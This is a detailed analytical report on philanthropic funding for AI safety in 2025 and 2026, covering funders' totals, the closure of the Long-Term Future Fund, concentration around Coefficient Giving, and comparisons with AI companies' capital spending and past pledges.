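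Grantees will spend much less than $1 billion in 2026. Redwood's grant works out to about $35 million a year and Epoch's to about $23 million. If the whole $1 billion paid for two years of work starting in mid-2026, grantees would spend $250 million in 2026, $500 million in 2027 and $250 million in 2028. If Coefficient Giving then committed only $500 million in 2027, its commitments would halve while its grantees' spending was still rising.

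Grantees' own announcements show the same delay. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a research non-profit, received commitments of more than $30 million from several funders during 2025. FAR.AI planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the following year, so the donors' totals jumped before most of the new researchers had started work.

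#### How much of the $1 billion is visible

By mid-October 2026 the two public lists showed $287 million of grants for the year, less than Coefficient Giving had committed in August. Manifund found that the lists omitted the grants to Resolution and Redwood and the $10 million for a mathematics institute. Adding these three brings the total to about $527 million. Public sources therefore account for a little over half of the expected $1 billion, and that amount is already more than Coefficient Giving listed for 2025.

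Investments in companies complicate the count. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to avoid having a financial interest in the policies their grantees work on. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in such companies by the end of 2027, though nobody knows what the shares will be worth. The records could count such an investment as AI safety spending, a gift to fight malaria, or both. It is unclear whether the $1 billion includes any of these investments.

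### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's second funder

Open Philanthropy's AI-labelled grants fell from about $72 million in 2022 to $46 million in 2023, while SFF's AI safety grants rose from about $7 million to $30 million. SFF's increase nearly equalled the Future Fund's total grants for AI safety.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has two sets of yearly totals, one from adding up the rounds in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the other from a chart on its homepage.

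| Year | Sum of announced rounds | Homepage chart | Amount for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $18.1 million | – | about $7 million |
| 2023 | $42.3 million | $33 million | about $30 million |
| 2024 | $24.0 million | $41 million | at least $13 million |
| 2025 | $34.9 million | $35 million | about $29 million |
| 2026 | $63.6 million so far | $64 million | – |

The 2023 rounds include $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate process that Tallinn also funded. Without that money, they total $32.7 million, which matches the homepage figure. For 2024, the homepage figure is $17 million higher than the total for the rounds. Some of that gap may come from an SFF committee that made grants that year without taking applications.

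SFF recommended $34.33 million in funding in 2025, of which about $29 million was for AI and about $2.5 million was for biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The rest was for other causes, including fertility, forecasting and mathematics.

SFF recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants in its 2026 Main Round, compared with an advance estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Tallinn is paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Tallinn's share is almost the same as the $34.33 million recommended to him in 2025, so nearly the whole increase comes from Moskovitz, who was already the field's largest donor. His contribution makes SFF less of an alternative for groups that his other grantmakers have turned down.

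The Freedom Track received $31.22 million, about ten times what SFF had expected. The Main Track received $13.49 million and the Fairness Track $8.02 million. The allocation of the remaining $10.40 million followed the recommenders' artificial average. SFF has since lowered the round's total by about $1.4 million, and it may change again.

Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that organises the round, wrote in September that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. His company declined to handle some grants that evaluators had recommended. It had also asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants, and later had to explain that they could not veto anything.

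Three smaller rounds are still to come, on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. They should add $6 million to $12 million to SFF's total for 2026, but probably little of that will go to AI safety.

### Four funders with less public records

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises rich donors on where to give. A staff member said it directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice the 2024 figure. A job advertisement listed $75 million, which covers all of Longview's causes. Longview set a target of $200 million for 2026 on a recruitment page it has since removed, and later promised only that the year would be "substantially bigger".

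Outsiders can't easily check these numbers. Longview Philanthropy sends reports on its private funds to donors but does not publish them, according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. It argues that this lets it support more ambitious or confidential projects. That is a reasonable trade-off for donors who can read the reports, but anyone measuring the field has to accept Longview's total without checking it or leave it out.

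Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2025. It plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, but that limit also covers animal welfare and work on democracy.

The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and concentrates on Europe and Asia. It raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months. By August 2026 it had "mobilized" more than $60 million that year and hoped to reach about $100 million. Mobilized money may include gifts Astralis persuaded others to make, so it may not equal grants paid.

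Lightcone Commons is the newest of these. Habryka announced it in July 2026 as a shared platform open to any donor giving away at least $100,000 that year. It uses a version of SFF's process. Donors choose which evaluators to follow, and when several want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Without such a rule, each donor has a reason to wait for another to pay.

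The platform charges 3 percent on top of the grants and the evaluators receive another 2 percent, with lower rates for very large donors. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026) calls the idea excellent and urgently needed. Its author is one of the evaluators and will share in those fees, but he had also taken part in four of SFF's rounds and knew the method well.

The organisers first expected to grant $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million. By 1 November 2026 the estimate had risen to about $45 million. The platform had not yet published a list of grants, though Manifold Markets, which runs a forecasting website, had announced that it was receiving $275,000.

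### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund shrank while almost every other funder grew. It granted $6.67 million in 2023 and $5.4 million in 2024, then only $1.2 million in 2025, when it made 20 grants instead of the usual 100 to 200. EA Funds' grant database is missing about 123 of the fund's grants, but it agrees exactly with the fund's separate payout chart for 2025, so missing records don't explain the fall.

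The fund still had about $3.7 million when it closed in August 2026, more than three times what it had granted in 2025. Its shortage of money in 2023 therefore does not explain the closure.

*Closing the LTFF*, by the fund's outgoing lead, gives several reasons for the closure. When the fund started in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety. By 2026 larger funders had their own programmes for technical research, policy, training and people changing careers. The LTFF had chosen part-time managers because it wanted the judgement of people who spent most of their week doing the work themselves. Those managers now had other work they thought was more useful. Habryka, for example, was starting Lightcone Commons.

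Some of the grants that the lead was most excited about were also the hardest, legally, for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the fund's parent charity, to make, because they went to individuals or companies, or to work close to politics. He found himself considering only grants that the charity could comfortably handle. He thought its caution was reasonable but did not want to work under it.

These reasons explain the closure better than they explain the fall in 2025, which the lead did not discuss directly. But a fund run by busy part-timers will probably slow down before it closes, so the same reasons may explain part of the fall.

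About $2.8 million of the remaining money is going to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to the Transformative AI Fund. The LTFF's managers chose not to pass on its name because they thought its record reflected their own judgement and that a new team should earn its own reputation. By 1 November the new fund had published no grants.

Funders still make small grants. BlueDot Impact had given away only about $12,000 before 2026, but by 1 November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million. Its 95 grants for career changes averaged about $59,000, and its 1,181 rapid grants averaged about $3,000. Coefficient Giving handed its career programme to BlueDot in September.

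Manifund still gives outsiders, called regrantors, budgets to make grants, as the Future Fund did. Its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and it wanted to raise $5 million for 2026. Manifund (2026) points to Timaeus, a research group that started with $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors in 2023 and later merged with Resolution. Manifund calculates that if this money had bought shares, they would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the programme has spent to date.

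The comparison doesn't show very much, because a company's valuation reflects what investors expect to earn, whereas Resolution's $160 million is money that a funder expects it to spend. The grant shows that Coefficient Giving thinks highly of the people involved, but nobody can yet tell whether their research makes AI safer.

The largest donors are giving more than ever, but people who want to give small amounts, such as $500, have lost two of their best-known options. Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which was open to the public, and another fund has replaced the LTFF. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) explains that its earlier evaluation of the LTFF does not carry over to the new fund.

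### Adding up the field

Manifund's bulletin, as it stood on 1 November 2026, is the most complete list of funders for 2025 and 2026. The totals below are sums of its rows.

| Funder | 2025 (millions) | Expected 2026 (millions) | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 | $1,000 | Its own expectation in September |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 | Estimate from its stated plans |
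| Longview Philanthropy | $60 | $200 | Target on a page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 | $100 | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100 | Its plan in August |
| SFF | $35 | $64 | Main Round recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 | Expected size of first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 | $40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 | $20 | Estimate |
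| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11 | Projected from grants to November |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | $10 | Share of a pledge lasting several years |
| Manifund | $6 | $8 | Projected from grants to November |
| LTFF and Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 | $4 | Money left when the LTFF closed |
| Total | $566 | $1,852 | |

Some money appears in more than one funder's total. Coefficient Giving funds much of BlueDot's grantmaking. The Tactical Opportunities Fund, which makes fast grants on behalf of several donors, put about $2.8 million through Manifund in 2026. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) describes a joint call with Macroscopic, worth about $10 million, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Astralis and Macroscopic may both count that money. The Lightcone Commons figure includes about $2 million of the LTFF's last money.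 It is unclear whether Coefficient Giving's total includes the roughly $34 million that Moskovitz gave through SFF and Lightcone Commons.

If all of these are double counts, the overlap is about $60 million, or 3 percent of the 2026 total. Manifund is therefore right that it does not change the overall picture.

Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis and the OpenAI Foundation account for $650 million of the expected total, and all four figures are plans, limits or guesses. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November, and without its figure the total falls to $1.6 billion. Manifund's grants database lists $25 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2026, not $40 million.

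A much more cautious total, counting only grants with some public trace, is about $600 million: $527 million from Coefficient Giving, $63 million from SFF and $7 million from Manifund. The final figure for 2026 will almost certainly be higher, and Coefficient Giving alone will take it past $1 billion if it meets its own expectation. But the $1.85 billion is a forecast, and much of it depends on organisations doing in two months what they hoped to do in a year.

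The 2025 total is firmer because the year is over, but it isn't exact. Replacing the $409 million for Coefficient Giving with the funder's own count of $351 million lowers the total to $508 million. But the table has no 2025 figure for Astralis and leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which listed $7.08 million of grants that year.

#### How much depends on Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving supplied 72 percent of the 2025 total, or 69 percent using its own lower count. It is expected to supply 54 percent in 2026, or 62 percent excluding the OpenAI Foundation.

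Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share of the total and adding the squares. One divided by that sum gives the number of equally large funders that would be just as concentrated. Eight funders gave money in 2025, but funding was as concentrated as if it had come from 1.8 equal funders. For 2026 the figure is 3.0, if the plans hold. Funding is becoming less concentrated, but most of the change comes from the funders whose figures are least certain.

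These shares are based on who chose the grants, which differs slightly from who supplied the money. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all its causes. Moskovitz and Tuna supplied the full 72 percent if none of that money went to AI, and 37 percent if $200 million of it did. Their share was probably much closer to 72 percent, since Coefficient Giving works on about a dozen causes, but it has not published how much of the other donors' money went to AI.

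The couple are unlikely to run out of money soon. In late 2025, Moskovitz had about $11 billion and Good Ventures had about $10 billion more, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Spending $1 billion on AI grants in a year would use about 5 percent of the combined total. A sharp fall in their investments, as in 2022, or a change of mind about what to support, as in 2024, seems a more realistic danger.

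The field could survive such a loss better than it could have in 2022. In 2025 all the other funders in the table together gave just under $160 million, compared with about $40 million for AI safety from SFF, the LTFF and the Future Fund in 2022. But many organisations have since hired on the assumption that Coefficient Giving will keep funding them, and the other funders could not replace $1 billion a year.

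### When funding passed its 2022 level

The date of the recovery depends on whether one counts field-building and whether the 2022 total includes the Future Fund. The table covers the same three funders throughout: Open Philanthropy (later Coefficient Giving), SFF and the LTFF. The narrow count uses grants listed under AI for 2022 to 2024 and the technical team's figure for 2025. The broad count adds all of Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants for longtermist community growth, except its grant to EA Funds, and uses Coefficient Giving's own series from 2024.

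| Count | 2022 without the Future Fund | 2022 with the Future Fund | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $84 million | $108–114 million | $80 million | $81 million | at least $187 million |
| Broad | $149 million | $207–213 million | no figure | $185 million | $381 million |

On the narrow count, funding passed its 2022 level in 2025, whether or not the 2022 total includes the Future Fund. On the broad count, it passed the 2022 level in 2024 if the Future Fund is excluded, and in 2025 if it is included. The broad figures for 2022 are deliberately high because they include the $34 million that the Future Fund had given to effective altruism by June and community grants with little connection to AI. If some of that money should not count, 2024 compares more favorably with 2022.

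Counting other funders could also change the recovery date slightly. Longview directed about $30 million or less in 2024, and adding that would bring the broad total for the year to roughly its 2022 level, with the Future Fund included in the 2022 figure. A fair comparison would also add Longview's 2022 grants.

2025 is the safest date for the recovery because it doesn't depend on fine distinctions. Coefficient Giving's technical team alone gave $157 million that year, well above the narrow total for 2022, even when that total includes the Future Fund.

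## Safety grants set against the capital spending of AI companies

Private donors gave more to AI safety in 2025 than in 2022, but technology companies also spent far more on AI. In 2025, Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft and Meta spent about $416 billion on capital expenditure (capex), which covers things a company will use for years, such as data centres, servers and chips. That was about 735 times the $566 million in AI safety funding on Manifund's list for that year. On current plans, the ratio for 2026 will be about 394 to 1.

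Advocates of more safety funding often cite ratios like these to argue that the work is neglected. The ratios show how small the field is compared with the industry, but they are weak evidence of how much more money the field could use well.

### Capital spending from 2022 to 2026

| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | – | $28 billion | – | about $159 billion |
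| 2023 | $53 billion | $32 billion | $41 billion | $28 billion | $155 billion |
| 2024 | $83.9 billion | $52.5 billion | $75.6 billion | $39.2 billion | $251 billion |
| 2025 | $134.7 billion | $91.5 billion | $118 billion | $72.2 billion | $416 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $170 billion | $135–145 billion | $720–740 billion |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) and *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, two yearly reviews on Platformonomics, Charles Fitzgerald's blog about cloud computing. The company figures for 2023 follow from the growth rates in the first review. For example, Amazon's capital spending grew 57 percent to $83.9 billion in 2024, so it must have been about $53 billion in 2023. The four companies' figures add up to the $155 billion the review gives for 2023.

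The 2022 total is less certain. It comes from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart of spending by the largest data-centre companies. The chart's totals for 2023 and 2025 are within about $1 billion of those in the table, but its 2024 total is $10 billion lower. Voronoi's figure for 2022 is $162 billion, which includes Oracle, so $159 billion for the other four companies is probably about right.

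The companies forecast total capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026 when they reported their third-quarter results. Fitzgerald (2026) lists the forecasts in *Follow the CAPEX*, and the same range appears in EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). The range looks achievable. The companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so they need to spend $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter, and they spent over $210 billion in the third. The often-quoted figure of $725 billion is out of date. It matches the top of the $695 billion to $725 billion range in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), published after the first-quarter results, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their forecasts.

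The companies' own results differ slightly from the table. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* gives $91.4 billion for 2025, and Meta (2026) reports $72.22 billion. Amazon reports $128.3 billion instead of the table's $134.7 billion because it subtracts incentives and proceeds from equipment sales, while Platformonomics adds finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases). Epoch AI points out that the companies also define capex differently. For example, Alphabet reports only cash payments, while Microsoft includes new finance leases and equipment received but not yet paid for.

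Such details involve very large sums by the standards of AI safety. CFO Dive reports that an accounting change cut Microsoft's 2026 forecast from $190 billion to about $175 billion, mainly because more of its future data-centre leases would no longer count as capex. That $15 billion is eight times what all the donors on Manifund's list expect to give to AI safety in 2026. (Microsoft later took off another $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.)

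### Did the gap widen after 2022?

The ratios of 735 and 394 come from dividing capex by the most complete list of funders:

- 2025: $416 billion ÷ $0.566 billion = 735
- 2026: $730 billion ÷ $1.852 billion = 394

The 2026 calculation uses the midpoint of the capital spending range. The list of funders starts in 2025, so it can't show what happened after 2022. The best series for that is the combined giving of Coefficient Giving, SFF and the LTFF, which has a narrow count and a broad count that adds field-building. The 2022 figures include the FTX Future Fund.

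| Year | Capex | Narrow count | Ratio | Broad count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | $108–114 million | 1,400–1,470 | $207–213 million | 750–770 |
| 2023 | $155 billion | $80 million | 1,940 | no figure | – |
| 2024 | $251 billion | $81 million | 3,100 | $185 million | 1,360 |
| 2025 | $416 billion | at least $187 million | at most 2,220 | $381 million | 1,090 |
| 2026 (expected) | $730 billion | no figure | – | $1,068 million | 680 |

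The ratio of AI companies' capex to safety grants rose until 2024 and then began to fall. On the narrow count, it more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, because grants fell by about a quarter while capex rose by more than half. In 2025 grants grew faster than capex on both counts, but not by enough to bring the ratio back to its 2022 level. On the broad count, the ratio should fall below that level in 2026 if Coefficient Giving commits the $1 billion it expects to.

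Without the Future Fund, the broad ratio for 2022 is about 1,070, almost the same as in 2025. In dollars, the gap is much wider now than in 2022, however it is counted.

Donors have to increase their giving very quickly to keep up with capex. Epoch AI found that the combined capex of the four companies and Oracle grew 72 percent a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling about every 15 months. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. The three funders would then need to commit almost $1.5 billion to hold the ratio at 680.

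#### Promises on one side, payments on the other

These ratios count a grant when the donor promises it, but mostly count capex when the company pays it. If grantees spend each grant evenly over two years, starting in the middle of the year it was promised, they will spend $463 million in 2026 from that year's grants, $283 million from 2025 grants and perhaps $50 million from 2024 grants. Using this total of about $800 million would raise the 2026 ratio from 394 to over 900.

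Counting promised spending by both safety funders and AI companies would not make the gap look small. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments for equipment, inventory and energy, according to Fitzgerald. Dividing that figure by one year's grants would be misleading, though, because Alphabet built up the commitments over more than a year and will pay them over many.

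Counting only what each side uses up in a year makes the capital spending figure much smaller. Alphabet's servers generally last six years and its data centres from seven to 40, and the company spreads their cost over those years as depreciation. Its depreciation was $21.1 billion in 2025, less than a quarter of what it spent on new buildings and equipment. Comparing that figure with grantees' yearly spending would be fairer in one way, though it would mostly reflect decisions Alphabet made some years earlier.

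### How much of the capex is for AI?

No company says exactly how much of its capital spending is for AI. Amazon reports spending separately for its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, which accounted for $96.5 billion of the company's $134.7 billion in capital spending in 2025. The other $38 billion went to warehouses, trucks, satellites and the rest of the company. Excluding that $38 billion lowers the 2025 ratio from 735 to 668.

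Alphabet says the vast majority of its capex went to technical infrastructure, about 60 percent of that for servers and 40 percent for data centres and networking. Google DeepMind trains new AI models on this infrastructure, but Google also uses it to run search, advertising and YouTube, and rents part of it to customers for ordinary computing. If half of the four companies' remaining $378 billion was for AI, the ratio would be 334 to 1. For it to fall to 100 to 1, AI's share of the full $416 billion would have to be 14 percent.

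Capex also excludes some spending on AI. Microsoft rents computing power from smaller companies and records the rent as a running cost. Meta owns only 20 percent of the $27 billion data-centre project it is building in Louisiana, and will pay to use the buildings. Adding Oracle, which isn't among the four companies, brings Voronoi's total for 2025 to $448 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't included either, although they rent much of their computing power from companies that are. It is unclear whether these omissions outweigh the capex unrelated to AI.

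### Adding company and government safety work

There is no established current total for what companies spend on their own safety researchers, or for what governments spend on safety research and on institutes that test AI systems. Company accounts usually report all research together, as Meta's do, without separating out safety.

A 2023 estimate put the annual cost of the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Conjecture, a small British company, at $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The figure is the number of safety researchers times their average salary, doubled to cover office space, benefits, computing and other costs. It was probably too low even then, because a researcher at a large AI company can use far more computing power than one at a non-profit. It is surely much too low now that the companies have grown and pay some researchers millions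 of dollars a year.

Governments had a larger effect on the 2023 ratio. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million, about $125 million, for the taskforce that later became its AI Security Institute. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) was also running a two-year, $20 million safety research programme, $5 million of which came from Open Philanthropy.

| What counts as safety spending in 2023 | Total | Ratio to capex |
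|---|---|---|
| Grants from the three funders, narrow count | $80 million | 1,940 |
| Also company safety teams and the NSF's own money | $120 million | 1,300 |
| Also the British money, spread over five years | $145 million | 1,070 |
| Also the British money, all in 2023 | $245 million | 630 |

The five-year period is only an illustration, since the announcement was unclear about the timing. But the last two rows show that one government's announcement can affect the result more than the companies' entire estimated spending.

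The visible programmes for 2026 are small by comparison. Manifund mentions several that its own totals leave out:

- Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has promised British safety and security researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year.
- The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million, or roughly $36 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, along with some of the philanthropic funders already on Manifund's list.
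- Mercor, a company that supplies experts to help train AI systems, has promised $5 million.

Even if all of the Alignment Project's money were new and counted toward 2026, these would add about $91 million and lower the ratio only from 394 to 376. Company spending on in-house safety teams and government spending on safety institutes could change the ratio much more. The next table assumes generous round numbers for both.

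| What counts as safety spending in 2026 | Total | Ratio to capex |
|---|---|---|
| Expected philanthropy | $1.85 billion | 394 |
| Also the three programmes above | $1.94 billion | 376 |
| Also $1 billion of companies' own research (assumed) | $2.94 billion | 248 |
| Also $500 million from governments (assumed) | $3.44 billion | 212 |

The $1 billion would pay for 500 researchers who earn $1 million each and cost their employers twice that. Companies and governments would have to spend almost $5.5 billion between them to bring the ratio down to 100 to 1. So the ratio very likely remains in the hundreds, but the difference between, say, 250 and 400 means little.

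Some work is also hard to classify. Companies need models that follow instructions before they can sell them, so they would pay for some research on controlling models even if they had no interest in preventing catastrophes. Counting all of this research as safety spending would make the companies look more cautious than they are, but excluding all of it would leave out work that outside safety groups rely on.

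### Research budgets, researchers and papers

Research budgets are a fairer comparison for safety grants than capex is, because both research budgets and grants go mostly to paying people. Meta spent $57.4 billion on research and development in 2025, about 100 times all the philanthropic funding on Manifund's list. On the broad count of grants from the three funders, the ratio of Meta's R&D spending to grants fell from 237 in 2024 to 151 in 2025. The capex ratio also fell.

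Meta's research budget covers much more than AI models, including apps and headsets. The four companies together must spend considerably more on research than Meta alone. Adding research budgets to capital spending would count some money twice. Alphabet, for example, attributes part of the growth in its research costs to depreciation, which is the cost of servers and other equipment it bought earlier.

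Public research grants resemble the safety funders' work more closely still. The NSF spends about $1 billion a year on computer science, and it contributed $7.5 million a year to the safety programme, or 0.75 percent of that amount. Both figures are for academic grants, so the low share is harder to explain by the cost of chips and buildings. However, the programme covered only one part of safety research, and other NSF grants may have helped with the same problems.

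If a safety researcher costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, the $566 million of grants from 2025 would pay for about 1,130 researchers for one year. Meta had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025, about 70 times as many. Most of them do not build AI models, so the ratio of AI developers to safety researchers is probably much lower than the ratio of capital spending to safety grants.

A direct count would be better, but there is no agreed list of people to count. In 2023, just over 200 researchers listed "AI safety" on their Google Scholar profiles, and many of them worked at companies and non-profits. That figure leaves out anyone who works on the same problems under another name.

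This problem is worse for counts of papers. Suppose 10,000 machine learning papers come out in a year, of which 100 are about catastrophic risks and another 1,000 are about making models reliable or understanding how they work. Safety's share is 1 percent if only the first group counts and 11 percent if both do. If each paper in the second group counts as a tenth of a paper in the first, the share is 2 percent. One rough estimate, made with this kind of discount, was that universities contributed about as much to AI safety as effective altruist donors did. The answer depends largely on the discount, which is a guess.

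### Does the ratio show neglect?

Almost any other spending looks small beside that of these companies. Meta's Reality Labs division, which makes headsets and smart glasses, lost $19.2 billion in 2025, 34 times what donors gave to AI safety. We can infer very little from this ratio about how much money Reality Labs or AI safety should get.

The argument that AI safety is neglected therefore depends on whether capital spending makes safety work more valuable. It might, because more computing power allows companies to build more capable systems sooner, which could increase the danger and leave less time to prepare. If so, and if companies underspend on precautions, as Coefficient Giving argues, safety spending that was adequate for the systems of 2022 could be far from adequate now.

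A simple model makes this assumption clearer. Like Berger, it assumes that the benefits of grants grow with the logarithm of spending, and it multiplies those benefits by R, the amount at stake. The next dollar of safety spending is then worth R ÷ S, where S is total safety spending. If R rises in proportion to capex, the value of that dollar is proportional to the ratio of capex to safety spending. But R may grow more slowly than capex, or hardly at all.

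From 2024 to 2026 capex should grow 2.9 times and the broad count of safety grants 5.8 times. The value of the next dollar would then change as follows:

| How the stakes grow | Value of the next dollar in 2026, if it was 1.00 in 2024 |
|---|---|
| In proportion to capex | 0.50 |
| With the square root of capex | 0.30 |
| Not at all | 0.17 |

In each case a dollar does less good than it did in 2024, but it could still do a great deal. The model can't show whether the 2024 level was far too low, and it leaves out other changes, such as new research ideas or better-trained applicants.

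There are good reasons to doubt that the stakes rise in proportion to capex. A company that builds a second data centre to serve more customers with the same model does not double the number of research problems. A method for detecting deception in that model would work on every copy. Policy work is even less closely tied to computing power. Tallinn's priorities for SFF include liability laws, off-switches and certification for data centres. Doubling the number of chips does not double the cost of drafting a good liability law.

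Higher prices also explain some of the growth. Platformonomics noted in spring 2026 that the companies' main complaint had shifted from a lack of capacity to the sharply rising cost of components. If memory chips become more expensive, capital spending rises without making AI any more dangerous.

The ratio could also improve even if nobody did any more safety research. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capex, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. If they had to cut capex, the ratio would fall.

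Still, growth in computing power does create some need for more safety work. New models need new tests, and some experiments are only informative on systems close to the most capable ones. Outside researchers also have to buy computing power at the same rising prices, so Nvidia's pledge could help them. The amount of useful safety work probably grows with the industry, but more slowly than capital spending does. The work applicants could do with more money is better evidence of neglect than the ratio of grants to capital spending.

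### Do a few donors have too much influence?

Some critics worry instead that a few wealthy people already have too much influence over which AI risks researchers study and which policies governments consider. The ratio of safety grants to capital spending doesn't address this concern, because a field can be tiny compared with the technology industry and still depend on a handful of people.

The staffing of the funders supports this concern. Manifund estimates that the organisations that expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026 have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, 75 of them at Coefficient Giving. Some people have a say at more than one funder. Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund and Caleb Parikh advises it, and both evaluate applications for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on an advisory board for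 Schmidt Sciences' safety programme. This is partly to be expected in a small field where few people have the relevant experience, but an applicant whose ideas these people dislike has fewer alternatives than the number of funders suggests.

Funders can also affect how people campaign. The company that organises SFF's rounds does not want to recommend grants for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. That is reasonable for a donor, but it would matter less if groups that disagreed about what counts as inflammatory could easily find money elsewhere.

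Defenders of the donors can reply that governments decide which policies to adopt, and that technology companies can spend far more money arguing against those policies. Testing this would require comparing the donors' policy grants with the companies' spending on lobbying and policy research. Capital spending is the wrong figure to use because it pays for assets such as data centres, not for efforts to persuade legislators.

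More donors would reduce the dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna, but not necessarily the dependence on the technology industry. The OpenAI Foundation, which may give the second-largest amount in 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI programme. If the foundation gives the $250 million that Manifund estimates, between an eighth and a seventh of the year's philanthropic funding will come from a donor whose wealth depends heavily on OpenAI's success.

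## Forecasts and pledges of future funding, then and now

The OpenAI Foundation is one of several new donors whose wealth comes from AI companies. Anthropic's founders, many of its employees and the company itself have promised to give away shares. On paper, these pledges and the foundation's assets are worth more than 200 times what donors expected to give to AI safety in 2026, though most of the money will probably go to other causes. Donors also made large pledges in 2022, but much of that money never arrived.

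### How the forecasts of 2022 turned out

| Forecast | What followed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The FTX Future Fund would give at least $100 million in 2022 | It awarded $160 million by 1 September, but did not pay all of it | 160 percent, counting promises |
| The Future Fund could give up to $1 billion in 2022 | The same $160 million | 16 percent |
| Open Philanthropy would give about $800 million to all causes in 2022 | It recommended a little over $650 million | 81 percent |
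| The Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions | It made no grants after November 2022 | Under 1 percent, even if "tens of billions" meant only $20 billion |

The $1 billion was an upper limit, so falling short of it did not break a promise. The last forecast, Open Philanthropy's own, was the serious mistake, because Open Philanthropy had lowered its funding bar expecting the money it forecast.

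The forecasters treated paper wealth in one company as money its owners could spend. Suppose investors pay $100 million for 1 percent of a company. The company is then valued at $10 billion, and a founder who owns half has $5 billion on paper. But only $100 million has changed hands, and nobody has offered to buy the other 99 percent at that price. If the founder tries to sell a large part of his stake, or customers lose confidence, the $5 billion can shrink quickly.

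Donations can fall short of forecasts even without a fraud like FTX's, which arguably no sensible forecast would have allowed for. Open Philanthropy's assets roughly halved in 2022, and it gave 19 percent less than planned that year. This is probably a better guide than FTX's collapse to how a fall in AI shares would affect donations. When an honest company's shares fall, its donors give less or later, whereas FTX's grantees lost the promised money and some had to return what they had already received.

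Funders' more recent forecasts have been both too low and too high. SFF's main round in 2026 and Coefficient Giving's expected total for that year both far exceeded what the funders had predicted months earlier. But the Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, and according to Manifund, the money does not seem to have materialised and the fund's website no longer mentions it.

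### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, pledged $25 billion in October 2025 for health and "AI resilience", its name for work on helping society cope with AI's risks. It set no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 it said it would grant $1 billion over the next year. Observer (2026) describes this as at least $1 billion "this year", which would make the deadline about three months earlier.

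| Stage | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged, with no deadline | $25 billion | October 2025 |
| Planned for about a year | $1 billion | March 2026 |
| Approved in grant agreements | over $750 million | late September 2026 |
| Paid to grantees | nearly $200 million | late September 2026 |
| AI resilience grants being finalised | over $130 million | June 2026 |
| AI resilience grantees | no published list | 1 November 2026 |

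By late September the foundation had paid out about a quarter of what it had approved, and 0.8 percent of the $25 billion. It counts approved agreements towards its $1 billion goal. According to a Chinese news item, 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, it had reached that goal by early December, after about eight months, and had paid out hundreds of millions of dollars. The one-year plan has therefore been reliable, at least as a forecast of commitments. It is weak evidence about the $25 billion, which would take 25 years at $1 billion a year.

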